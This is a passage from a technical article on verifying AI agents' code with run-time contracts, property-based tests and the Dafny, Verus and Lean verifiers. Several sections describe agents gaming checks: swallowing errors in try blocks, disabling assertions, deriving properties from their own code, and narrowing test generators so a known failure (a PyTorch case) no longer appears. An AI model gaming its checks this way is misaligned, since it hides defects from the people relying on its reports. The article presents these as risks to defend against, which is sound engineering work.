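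In total, the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination caught 47, or 9%. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work on new code, because the benchmark supplied tests that trigger each bug and a repaired version to expose wrong postconditions, and someone checking new code has neither. In the best combination, 73% of the postconditions compiled but only 39% were correct, so nearly half of those that compiled would have raised a false alarm on correct code.

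Many false alarms come from missing preconditions. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) examines a postcondition from the earlier study for a function that returns the largest prime factor of n. It requires the result to divide n and to have no smaller divisor other than 1. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a Python contract, reported a bug in the correct reference program at n = 1, which the task excludes. The postcondition is also very weak, because it doesn't require the largest factor and accepts 1 as a prime. A program that always returns 1 therefore passes for every n.

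Richter and Wehrheim had GPT-5 and two older models write preconditions as well as postconditions. With the preconditions added, the tools raised fewer false alarms on correct code, and the contracts still helped the tools find bugs in real software. In Richter and Wehrheim's format, failed preconditions and failed postconditions raise different errors, which preserves Meyer's division of blame between the caller and the called function.

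Newer models still make mistakes on full contracts. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 models on 40 new tasks, and no model got every contract right. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, and the proprietary models' wrong answers were often nearly correct. Automatically generated tests exposed some wrong contracts that the handwritten tests had accepted. Anyone who lets a model write the acceptance criterion therefore has to test the criterion too, preferably on outputs it should reject.

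Other work moves beyond single functions. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, which writes class invariants for C++ data structures and does so better than prompting a model directly. One good invariant can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions, so a person has far less to review. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) uses agents to write contracts for large systems software. These contracts can guide bug-finding tools or the translation of old C code into Rust.

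### What a run-time check can miss

An assertion checks code only on the inputs the program receives, so a team that wants to evaluate an agent's code on the day it is delivered has to supply inputs, from existing tests or a generator. A function that never returns never reaches its exit check, so a contract needs a time limit to catch an endless loop.

Some conditions cover too many values for a running program to check, such as all integers. Sorting, for instance, relies on a transitive comparison, meaning that if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a must come before c. An assertion can test this for the elements of one list, but that means checking a billion triples for a thousand elements, and the test doesn't cover values outside the list, as a proof can.

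Checks can also run at the wrong time. In Meyer's example, a caller confirms that a queue with limited space isn't full, but another process fills it before the caller adds its item, so the precondition is false when the call begins. A postcondition check runs only after the function body has finished, so it can detect that a payment function sent the wrong amount but can't reverse the payment. icontract checks class invariants before and after calls to an object's public methods, so if other code breaks an invariant by appending directly to a list inside the object, the violation goes undetected until the next such call.

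Anyone who controls how the program starts can turn the checks off. Python's `-O` option disables both plain assertions and, by default, icontract's. Code can also catch the error and carry on. Meyer found an Ada textbook in which a square root routine, given a negative number, printed a message and returned without reporting the failure to its caller. Eiffel forbids this by requiring a function that hits an exception to either try again or pass the failure on to its caller. Python has no such rule, so an agent can wrap the call in a `try` block that discards every error. The team should therefore keep the contract in a file that the agent can't edit, as the sorting wrapper allows, and run the acceptance tests with a fixed start-up command. Code running in the same Python process can still replace the functions that the check uses, so a stricter set-up runs the agent's function in one process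 and checks its output in another.

For released software, the Eiffel tutorial usually recommends turning checks off or keeping only preconditions, depending on speed, how serious errors would be and how far the team trusts the code. A team that hasn't read the agent's code has less reason to trust it, and can keep the postconditions that are quick to check. Endres and colleagues compared their postconditions with TOGA, a method that adds expected results to automatically generated tests. TOGA could not have found 52 of their 64 bugs, because no generated test reached the faulty code. An assertion left on in production can still catch such a bug the first time a user triggers it.

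## Property-based tests as postconditions checked on generated inputs

In property-based testing, a library generates the inputs that run-time assertions need. The tester writes a property, a condition that should hold for every allowed input, and the library searches for an input that breaks it. Claessen and Hughes popularised the method in *QuickCheck* (2000) with a tool for Haskell, in which a property is a function that returns true or false. Many other languages now have a similar library. The best known for Python is Hypothesis.

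If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and f the agent's function, the claim under test is

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) for every input x.

A property-based test evaluates this on a sample, by default 100 inputs in Hypothesis.

### From a random draw to a small counterexample

A test for sorting can use the same two assertions as the run-time wrapper:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

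@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = agent_sort(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The generator here is `st.lists(st.integers())`, which draws lists of integers, including the empty list. Sorting has no precondition beyond the type, so every list is allowed. Suppose the agent wrote `sorted(set(xs))`, which puts the values in order but loses repeated ones. The test might then run like this:

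1. The generator draws [17, −4, 8, 17, 250].
2. The function returns [−4, 8, 17, 250].
3. The first assertion holds. The second fails, because 17 occurs twice in the input and once in the output.
4. Hypothesis shrinks the input. It deletes elements and lowers numbers, reruns the test after each change, and keeps the change only if the test still fails. Deleting −4, 8 and 250 leaves [17, 17]. Deleting a 17 as well would make the test pass, so both stay. Lowering both to 0 gives [0, 0], which Hypothesis reports.

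The list [0, 0] makes it easy to see that repeated values cause the failure, whereas the original list also contains a negative number and a large one that could be the cause. Shrinking stops when none of the changes it tries keeps the test failing, so it doesn't always find the smallest failing input. Hypothesis also saves the failing input and retries it in the next run, which quickly shows whether the agent's repair worked.

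Without the second assertion, the test would still accept 20 of the 40 candidates for [3,1,2], no matter how many lists the generator draws. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) introduce the method with a weaker test like this in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, and point out that a quicksort that drops elements passes it.

### Four common kinds of property

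Naziri and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 5 write tests for ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They had a language model classify 500 of the tests by what each mainly checked. A second model assigned the same broad category to 82% of an audit sample. The table gives the four most relevant kinds of test, with an example of each. The sorting examples assume the function leaves `xs` unchanged.

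| Kind of property | Example | Share of the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant of one output | `assert Counter(agent_sort(xs)) == Counter(xs)` | 47.5% |
| Relation between two runs | `assert agent_sort(xs) == agent_sort(xs[::-1])` | 21.3% |
| Agreement with a reference | `assert agent_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)` | 19.3% |
| Round trip | `assert decode(encode(x)) == x` | 3.5% |

Most of the remaining tests checked that the program rejects invalid input.

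For [3,1,2], the invariant in the first row accepts all six orderings, while comparison with Python's `sorted` accepts only the correct one. A reference implementation is therefore the strongest of these checks when one exists. It can be slow, because it only has to handle test inputs. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends writing both a fast and a simple quadratic version of an algorithm and comparing their answers. Sometimes one function in a program can serve as the reference for another. In one of the PostgreSQL tests, the agent compared a function that returns the n-th value in a range of rows with one that returns all the values in the range. The test found a case where the first function returned nothing although the value existed.

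The second row requires a list and its reverse to give the same result. It doesn't rule out any particular output for [3,1,2], and a function that always returns the empty list passes. Relations like this are most useful when nobody can say what the right output is. For example, a server that runs a language model has no single correct response to a prompt, but the response shouldn't depend on which other requests the server is handling. Tests can also use equivalences from manuals. For instance, a scheduled job marked `@weekly` runs at the same times as one marked `0 0 * * 0`.

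A round-trip test checks that decoding an encoded value returns the original, but it doesn't check the encoded form itself, so an encoder and decoder that both return their input unchanged pass.

### What sampling misses

If a bug shows on a fraction p of generated inputs, a test that draws n inputs independently misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of draws that show the bug | Missed by 100 draws | Missed by 1,000 draws | Missed by 10,000 draws |
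|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If a bug shows on one generated input in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching it, which takes three seconds at a millisecond per input. With the default of 100 inputs, the test misses even a bug that shows on 3% of inputs about one time in 20. If the property accepts the wrong result, the test can't catch the bug however many inputs it tries.

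The value of p depends on the generator as much as on the bug. Suppose we test the function that loses repeated values on lists of five numbers. If the generator picks each number evenly from a million possibilities, about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, and 100 draws miss the bug 99.9% of the time. If it picks from the ten digits, 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and five draws miss the bug only 0.3% of the time.

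Hypothesis samples unevenly, favouring small numbers, boundary values and repeats, and reusing constants from the program's source code. This makes it much better than uniform sampling at finding common kinds of bugs. Its draws also aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide.

Random generation can work poorly when few inputs satisfy the precondition. Binary search needs a sorted list, and a random list of ten different numbers has a 1 in 10! (3,628,800) chance of being sorted. If the test generates random lists and discards the unsorted ones, nearly all of those left will be very short. Hypothesis stops with an error when a test discards too many inputs, and Claessen and Hughes gave QuickCheck functions for observing the distribution of the test data. The usual solution is to build valid inputs directly, in this case by generating any list and sorting it.

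Discarding inputs can also hide a class of bugs. The PostgreSQL test above discards every query that the server rejects, so it cannot catch the server rejecting a valid one.

matklad describes a bug in Rust's regular-expression library that another programmer's generic test generator had missed. The pattern `.abb|b` should match all of "zabb", but the library returned only "b". A random four-letter string ends in "abb" once in 17,576 draws if the generator uses the whole lowercase alphabet, and once in 27 if it uses only a, b and z. matklad wrote a generator for the purpose, which found this bug and a second one, though matklad concedes that knowing the bug in advance makes this weak evidence. *PBT-Bench*, a benchmark by Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can do this without such a hint. It plants 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, designed so that default random inputs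 almost never trigger them. The agent has to work out the property from the documentation and then write a generator that reaches the bug.

### Agents that test existing software

Early results were poor. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, 2023) gave models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries. In the best configuration, with GPT-4, only about 42% of the tests ran without error and passed, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

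Those models wrote tests but couldn't run them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does both. It reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties that the module's developers claim or rely on, writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the fault is in the test, which it then rewrites, or in the program, in which case it files a report. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and filed 984 reports, at an average cost of $5.56.

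One report concerned a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes returned negative random numbers when it should return only non-negative ones. Another concerned an Amazon library's function for splitting a dictionary into chunks. Joined together, the chunks should give back the original, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly. The maintainers of both libraries accepted fixes.

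Other reports were based on a wrong property. The agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday, but the function didn't always do so for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, though confusing. The agent also assumed that a class called `LookupDict` would behave like a dictionary, which its maintainer had never intended.

Naziri and colleagues tested the same agent on their ten programs with the newer Claude Opus 5, alongside Proptest-AI, the method from the 2023 study. The share of real bugs in the two studies depends heavily on how much filtering came before the count:

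| What people reviewed | Real bugs |
|---|---|
| Proptest-AI: 30 failures of its tests (Naziri and colleagues) | 13% |
| The agent: 30 failures of its final tests (Naziri and colleagues) | 30% |
| The agent: 50 of its reports, from the 80% that a model ranked highest (Maaz and colleagues) | 56% |
| The agent: the 21 reports with a perfect score from a model (Maaz and colleagues) | 86% |

The samples are small, so the 30% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 48%. The two reviewers whose scores produced the 56% often disagreed before discussing them. Maaz and colleagues estimated a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% to all 984 reports, but their sample left out the lowest-ranked fifth of reports, so the true cost was probably higher.

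The second row matters most to someone who uses these tests to accept or reject code. When a test in the agent's final set failed, usually the test was wrong and the program was correct. An automatic gate built on such tests would reject a lot of correct code, or send an agent to repair code that wasn't broken.

After more filtering, including a human reading of every candidate, Naziri and colleagues sent 180 reports to maintainers, who have confirmed 109 and rejected only 3. The rest are still open. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 reports were of crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The others were of wrong results, which are hard to notice without a property to check them against. MetaMut, a specialised tool that generates programs to crash compilers, found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found 4 different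 ones. Naziri and colleagues suggest using such a tool to generate the inputs and a language model to write the properties.

Neither study shows how many properties were too loose, because a loose property produces no failure to review. The prompt used by Maaz and colleagues suggests that loose properties do occur, since it offers `set(sort(x)) == set(x)` as a model invariant for sorting. This is the weak clause from the first section. A sort that drops repeated values passes it on every input, even if the tester also checks the order.

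Finding more bugs isn't always useful to the people who have to fix them. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) presents a property-based testing library that the monitoring company Datadog built for coding agents, and reports 535 previously unknown bugs across 26 systems. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles asks whether bugs that billions of people have never hit were that important. A generator's inputs can be very different from those of real users, so how often generated inputs trigger a bug is a poor guide to how often it will affect anyone.

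### Properties as feedback while an agent writes code

An agent can also use a failed property to work out what to repair. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, gave a model one attempt to fix each program that had failed a test, describing the same failure in one of two ways. The first description gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The second named the broken property, for example that the prime factors returned for 4 multiply to 2 instead of 4. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, 28.1% of programs were correct before the repair, compared with 32.0% after a repair using the plain test result and 36.2% after one using the property.

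Shorter counterexamples also helped more than longer ones. When several inputs exposed the same bug, He and colleagues compared showing the model the shortest with showing it the longest. On easy problems, the shortest raised the share of correct programs by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. This is a good reason to shrink a failing input before passing it to an agent, although the three models tested are now old.

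It is less clear whether simply telling a current agent to use property-based tests improves its work. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write the zstd decoder mentioned earlier under 26 different instructions, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use QuickCheck", and checked the results with hidden tests. Naming a technique mostly led to worse results than giving no instruction. When asked to test on random inputs, the model often generated worthless ones that repeatedly ran the same parts of the code.

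Luu's follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, found that the newer model generated much better inputs. But it passed every hidden test in over 99% of runs, almost regardless of the instruction, so the task was no longer useful for comparing the techniques. On a harder task, implementing the email protocol IMAP, some instructions gave somewhat better results than no instruction, at a higher cost.

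Toolmakers have adopted the method anyway. The Hypothesis team has turned the agent from the Python study into a command for the coding tool Claude Code. Amazon's coding tool Kiro derives properties from the written requirements and tests the agent's code against them. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends property tests to teams that use coding agents, along with end-to-end tests and comparisons between two versions of a program. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code.

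### When one model writes both the code and the property

A model that misreads a task may make the same mistake in both the code and the property. Suppose that, in the earlier request to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4], the user wants [1,3,4]. If the model writes code that correctly keeps one copy of each element, and a strong property that requires the same behavior, the code will pass on every generated input even though it returns [1,2,3,4] for the user's list.

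He et al. call this a cycle of self-deception, and argue that properties reduce it because checking an answer is easier than finding one. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct program for 63 and verified solutions correctly for 87. The gap was largest on the 34 hard problems, where it wrote 11 correct programs and verified solutions correctly for 26. Verification failed on the other 8, and if the model also wrote wrong programs for those problems, up to 8 of its 23 wrong programs could pass the check.

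They also discard any property that contradicts the example tests supplied with the task, which raises the figure from 26 to 30. One example from the user, [1,2,3,2,4] giving [1,3,4], would be enough to expose the misreading above. But this filter only removes properties that reject a correct result. "The output is no longer than the input" would survive because it holds for every correct example of removing duplicates, even though it also accepts an empty list for any input.

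The model may also take the property from the code it is checking. In the study of ten programs, 78% of the agent's properties came from documentation and 14% from code, but for the servers that run language models, 38% came from code. If an agent reads its own new function and writes a property describing what it already does, the test will pass whether or not the function meets the request. The property should come from the request, preferably before the code is written.

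An agent can also make a test pass by narrowing the generator, which has the same effect as adding a precondition. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges the values in an array, the agent found and reported a failure when there were no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so running that test alone would not have revealed the failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude. A team can also require a person to approve every change to the generator, as they would a change to the specification.

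## Proving a postcondition in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Instead of testing the claim P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) on a sample of inputs, a verifier tries to prove it for every input, without running the program. In Dafny, the precondition P goes in a `requires` clause and the postcondition Q in an `ensures` clause. A contract for sorting an array in place looks like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
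  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

The `modifies` clause lets the method change the array. The first `ensures` clause requires ascending order. The second compares multisets, which record how often each value occurs, so the result must be a permutation of the original array. For the input [3,1,2], the contract allows only [1,2,3]. The agent has to write a body that meets the contract, along with any hints Dafny needs to prove that it does.

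### How Dafny turns code into a formula

Leino, who designed Dafny, explains in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software* (2016) how it checks a program against its contract. Dafny translates the program into Boogie, a simpler language built for verification. The Boogie tool then generates verification conditions, logical formulas whose truth guarantees that the code meets its contract. An SMT solver, usually Z3, tries to prove them.

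Boogie works backwards from the postcondition. For each statement S, it calculates the weakest precondition wp(S, Q), the least that must be true before S for Q to be true after it. A few rules cover most code without loops:

| Statement | What must be true before it, so that Q is true after it |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Q, with e in place of x |
| `S` followed by `T` | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| `if E { S } else { T }` | (E ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬E ⇒ wp(T, Q)) |
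| `assert E` | E ∧ Q |

Dafny's guide for beginners has a method `Abs` that returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. With the postcondition that the result y is at least 0, the rules give

(x < 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ −x) ∧ (x ≥ 0 ⇒ 0 ≤ x).

The solver looks for a value of x that makes this formula false. If it proves that none exists, the postcondition holds for every integer. When a method has a precondition P, the formula becomes P ⇒ wp(body, Q). Dafny also adds its own conditions, for example that the program never divides by zero or reads past the end of an array.

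### Integer square root, step by step

Loops need something more, because the verifier can't tell in advance how many passes a loop will make. A post on Dafny's blog uses a method that finds the square root of N, rounded down to a whole number:

```dafny
method SquareRoot(N: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures N < (r+1)*(r+1)
  ensures r*r <= N
{
  r := 0;
  while (r+1)*(r+1) <= N
    invariant r*r <= N
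  {
    r := r+1;
  }
}
```

Together, the two `ensures` clauses require r·r ≤ N < (r+1)·(r+1). For N = 10, r goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The loop then stops because 4·4 = 16 is more than 10. The result, 3, satisfies the postcondition because 9 ≤ 10 < 16, and no other whole number does.

To prove this for every N, Dafny uses the loop invariant r·r ≤ N. Leino's rule for loops replaces the unknown number of passes with three obligations:

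1. The invariant is true at the start. There r = 0, and 0·0 ≤ N because N is a natural number.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Dafny assumes that r·r ≤ N and that the loop condition (r+1)·(r+1) ≤ N is true. After `r := r+1`, the invariant has to hold for the new r. By the rule for assignment, this means (r+1)·(r+1) ≤ N before the pass, which is exactly the loop condition.
3. The invariant implies the postcondition at exit. The loop stops only when its condition is false, so N < (r+1)·(r+1). Together with r·r ≤ N, that is the postcondition.

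In the last two obligations, r stands for any natural number that satisfies the assumptions, whether or not the program ever reaches it. Without the invariant, the third obligation would therefore have to hold for N = 10 and r = 5. The loop condition is false there because 36 is more than 10, but the postcondition is also false because 25 is more than 10. The proof would fail even though the program never reaches r = 5 with that input.

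The same obligations catch bugs. If the agent writes the loop condition as `r*r <= N`, the program returns 4 for N = 10. The second obligation fails at r = 3, because the loop runs again (9 ≤ 10) and the obligation then requires 16 ≤ 10, which is false.

An agent's guesses at invariants can't get a wrong program accepted, because Dafny has to prove each one. An invariant of `false` would imply any postcondition, but it fails the first obligation. So the person who set the task has to read the contract but not the invariants. The tool in the blog post, dafny-annotator, relies on Dafny to reject bad guesses. It asks a language model for five candidate hints, tries each one everywhere in the method that the syntax allows, and keeps the first that Dafny can prove.

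A proof of insertion sort has the same structure. The outer loop counts i from 0 to the length of the array. One invariant requires the first i elements to be in ascending order, and another requires the array to have the same multiset of values as at the start. For [3,1,2], the sorted part grows from nothing to [3], then [1,3], then [1,2,3]. When the loop ends, the sorted part is the whole array, so the two invariants imply the two clauses of the contract. The inner loop, which moves each new element into place, needs its own invariants. If the contract lacked the permutation clause, the agent could leave out the multiset invariants.

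### Termination measures

The three obligations don't show that a loop stops. If the agent forgets `r := r+1`, the invariant is still true at the start, a pass that changes nothing preserves it, and the third obligation is unchanged. But the program runs forever for any N above 0.

Dafny therefore also needs a termination measure, a value that falls on every pass and can't keep falling forever. A programmer can write one in a `decreases` clause, but Dafny often guesses it. According to Dafny's *Termination*, the guess for a loop that runs while A < B is B − A. The same subtraction works for the square root, where it gives N − (r+1)·(r+1). For N = 10, the measure is 9 at first, then 6, 1 and −6. It may end below zero as long as the loop then stops. Without `r := r+1`, the measure stays at 9 and Dafny rejects the method.

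Hoare's division program would fail this check, because the remainder never falls when y is 0.

Recursive calls need a measure too, usually a parameter that gets smaller. When no single number always decreases, the measure can be a list of numbers that Dafny compares from left to right, like letters in dictionary order. The Ackermann function A(m, n), a standard example, calls itself either with a smaller m and a possibly much larger n, or with the same m and a smaller n, so the pair (m, n) decreases in both cases.

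Some programs, such as one that processes a continuous stream of data, are meant to run forever. For these, the programmer can write `decreases *` on a loop to turn off its termination check. An agent could use this to skip a termination proof it can't find, but Dafny requires the same marker on the method that contains the loop, so a reviewer can find it without reading the body.

### Callers rely on the contract alone

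When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the call using the called method's contract, not its body. Leino translates the call into three steps: check that the arguments satisfy the precondition, give the result an arbitrary value, and assume that this value satisfies the postcondition. Dafny checks the called method's body separately, against the same contract.

Verification can scale to large programs because the verifier checks each call against the called method's contract instead of its body. Suppose a program has 20 methods and each calls the next one twice. If the verifier replaced every call with the body of the called method, the last body would appear 2¹⁹ = 524,288 times. With contracts, it checks each of the 20 bodies once. If an agent replaces a bubble sort with a merge sort and keeps the contract, Dafny only has to verify the new body, because no caller depended on the old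 one.

The drawback is that a caller can't rely on anything the contract leaves out. In the beginners' guide, the first contract for `Abs` guarantees only that the result is at least 0. A caller computes `Abs(3)` and asserts that the result is 3. The assertion is true, but Dafny rejects it because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same contract. Adding a clause that the result `y` equals the input `x` or `−x` lets Dafny prove the assertion.

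If a sorting method's contract lacks the permutation clause, methods that call it can become impossible to verify. Suppose `Smallest` sorts a copy of an array and returns the first element. Its contract requires a result that occurs in the original array and is no larger than any of its elements. If `Sort` guarantees only ascending order, the verifier must allow for a sort that turns [3,1,2] into [0,0,0], so it can't prove `Smallest`, even if the body of `Sort` is a correct merge sort. Hints inside `Smallest` can't help. The agent must do without `Sort`, or someone must strengthen its contract and prove its body again. The same problem affects every other method that relies on `Sort` to preserve an array's elements.

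If the contract of `Smallest` is also loose, though, the verifier reports no error. A missing clause causes an error only when a caller has to prove something that depends on it, so a program whose contracts are all loose can pass verification.

Dafny functions are an exception because the verifier can use their bodies when it checks a caller. A function consists of a single expression and can appear inside contracts.

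### What Verus adds for Rust

Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language often used for operating systems and other low-level software. The Verus overview explains that programmers write contracts and proofs in an extended form of Rust's syntax. Verus also uses Z3. It removes the proof material before compiling, so the finished program runs no slower.

Dafny's integers have no size limit, but Rust's usually do, so Verus requires a proof that no calculation overflows. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* gives the example of `octuple`, which multiplies a signed 8-bit integer by 8. The result must be between −128 and 127, so Verus rejects the function until a precondition limits the input to between −16 and 15.

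The square-root program has a bug of this kind when an agent translates it directly into Rust:

```rust
fn square_root(n: u32) -> (r: u32)
    ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1),
{
    let mut r: u32 = 0;
    while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
        invariant r * r <= n,
        decreases n - r,
    {
        r = r + 1;
    }
    r
}
```

If n is at least 65,535², r eventually reaches 65,535 and the loop condition multiplies 65,536 by itself, giving 2³², one more than the largest 32-bit value. Depending on the build settings, Rust either stops with an error or wraps to 0, in which case the loop runs past the correct answer. This affects only the 131,071 largest inputs, about one in 33,000. A test of 100 uniformly random inputs would miss it 99.7% of the time, whereas Verus reports a possible overflow. The contract itself can't overflow, because Verus evaluates `ensures` clauses and invariants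 with unlimited integers. Doing the multiplication in 64 bits fixes the bug, though the agent may have to add an invariant such as r ≤ 65,535 before Verus can prove that the product always fits.

Rust also makes some proofs easier. When two variables refer to the same data, a change through one can invalidate a fact the verifier has proved about the other. In Leino's Dafny program for reversing a linked list, the loop invariant therefore has to state that the reversed part and the remaining part share no memory. Rust's type system restricts such sharing, so a Verus proof can ignore most of it.

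Verus checks each loop separately from the function around it. According to Verus' *Loops and invariants*, the loop doesn't inherit the function's preconditions, so the programmer has to repeat any it needs as invariants. Checking loops separately makes large functions faster to verify, and programmers can turn it off with a setting.

### Lean's route: a theorem and a small kernel

In Lean, the program is a definition, and its correctness is a theorem about that definition. The absolute-value example, with its full postcondition, looks like this:

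```lean
def myAbs (x : Int) : Int :=
  if x < 0 then -x else x

theorem myAbs_correct (x : Int) :
    0 ≤ myAbs x ∧ (myAbs x = x ∨ myAbs x = -x) := by
  unfold myAbs
  split <;> omega
```

The theorem's statement is the specification. The last two lines are the proof, written in tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step. `unfold` replaces `myAbs` with its definition, `split` separates the cases x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and `omega` proves the arithmetic in each. Dafny verifies the same postcondition without any proof text.

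Tactics produce a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel treats the theorem as a type and the proof as a value of that type, as in the dependently typed signature for sorting. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty proof, the kernel would reject it. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that people who rely on a Lean proof have to trust only the kernel. They can also export the proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have themselves been verified.

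Dafny and Verus normally accept Z3's answer without checking a proof of it. Zhao and colleagues note that Z3 is a very large program with a known history of bugs, so a Lean proof offers more assurance. Proofs in all three languages still depend on the assumptions and axioms that the code's author writes into it.

Lean programs often use recursion where Dafny would use a loop, but the agent still has to find the invariant. Zhao and colleagues show this with a search through a sorted list for the first element at least as large as a target. In Dafny, one invariant is that every element before the current position is smaller than the target. In Lean, the recursive function takes a proof of the same fact as an extra argument and has to construct a new proof each time it calls itself with the next position.

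### What the agent writes and what the errors tell it

In the same search, the Dafny version needs three invariants and one assertion. The Verus version needs six invariants, one of which repeats a precondition, as well as a termination measure and a short proof that converts machine integers into mathematical ones. In Lean, the agent has to write out arguments that the solver finds in the other two. For example, it has to show that because the list is sorted, if the current element is large enough, every later one is too.

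| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent adds to the code | Invariants, assertions and sometimes termination measures | The same, plus limits on the size of numbers | A proof of each step, usually as tactics |
| What searches for the proof | Z3 | Z3 | The agent, with help from tactics |
| What decides that it passes | Z3's answer | Z3's answer, after Rust's own checks | The kernel |
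| What a failure message contains | The failed condition and its place in the code | The same, often with the clause and the call that broke it | The statement still to prove and the facts available |

The solver often needs little or no help. The dafny-annotator paper reports that Dafny could still prove 243 of 326 verified programs after every hint was removed. By contrast, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in a proof assistant similar to Lean, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. These are very different kinds of software, so the comparison is a better guide to the two styles of work than to the effort a given task would take.

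A useful error message shows the agent where to look. If code calls `octuple(20)`, Verus marks both the call and the violated precondition, `x1 < 16`. Dafny's messages distinguish a failed precondition from a failed postcondition, invariant or termination check, and an option adds a counterexample for some failures. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) returns these messages to the model after each attempt, along with its previous code and notes on what it has learned, for up to 20 attempts per task.

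In Lean, the message shows precisely what remains to be proved when a tactic fails, but the agent still has to find the next step, perhaps from a library of many thousands of theorems. Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors that Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025, made over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, the model soon fixed its syntax and type errors and spent the remaining rounds on the proof. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors throughout, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to having to satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, it often cited nonexistent theorems and misapplied real ones. Success rates differed accordingly, though newer models may make different mistakes.

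### Why a failed proof doesn't show that the code is wrong

When a property-based test fails, either the code or the property is wrong. A proof can fail because the code or the contract is wrong, but it can also fail because the verifier lacks a hint. For example, Dafny rejects `SquareRoot` without its invariant, even though the program and its contract are both correct.

No change to the solver can remove this problem entirely. Proving verification conditions is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can correctly settle all of them. The solver may run indefinitely or return "unknown". Verus therefore limits how much work Z3 may do, and counts a proof that reaches the limit as a failure. The limit doesn't depend on the computer's speed, so a slower machine doesn't change the result.

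Verus' *SMT solving and automation* lists several other reasons why Verus may reject a true statement. Many involve statements about all values, such as that `is_even(s[i])` is true for every position i in a list s. The solver can't try every i, so it uses this fact only when an expression of a certain form, called a trigger, appears in the problem. If the trigger is `is_even(s[i])`, Verus can't prove `s[3] % 2 == 0`, because that expression doesn't mention `is_even`. Once the agent adds `assert(is_even(s[3]))`, the proof succeeds. Similarly, Z3 may not try to prove that two lists with the same elements in the same order are equal until the code asserts that they are.

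Even a counterexample from the solver doesn't prove that the code has a bug. For `SquareRoot` without an invariant, the solver could report N = 10 and r = 5, values that never occur together when the program runs. An agent can check by running the method on N = 10. The result is 3, which satisfies the postcondition, so this counterexample doesn't reveal a bug. If the method had returned 4, the agent would have to change the code or the contract. The run-time assertions and generated inputs from the earlier sections are therefore still useful when a proof fails, because they can find an actual violation.

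In Lean, too, a failed tactic shows only that this attempt at a proof didn't work. To show that the code is wrong, the agent has to find an input that violates the specification, or prove that one exists.

A proof can also stop working when nobody has changed the code it covers. Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel, in *Making SMT-Based Verification Less Frustrating*, call this solver instability: a small change to the solver's input can alter the outcome or the time it takes. Verus' *Checklist* recommends splitting such a proof into smaller pieces or running the solver separately for that function. If a team accepts an agent's work only when every proof passes, an unstable proof can block a harmless change elsewhere in the program. The team should pin the versions of the verifier and the solver so that an upgrade doesn't cause failures that look like the agent's mistakes.

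## How often AI agents meet a formal specification they are given

Agents pass verifiers far more often than they did in 2024, but published success rates still range from under 10% to nearly 100%, mostly because the tasks differ. In some, the agent only adds hints to a finished program, while in others it must write the program, the proof and even the specification. The rate also depends on the language, how many functions have to work together, and whether the specification is correct.

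### From missing hints to whole programs

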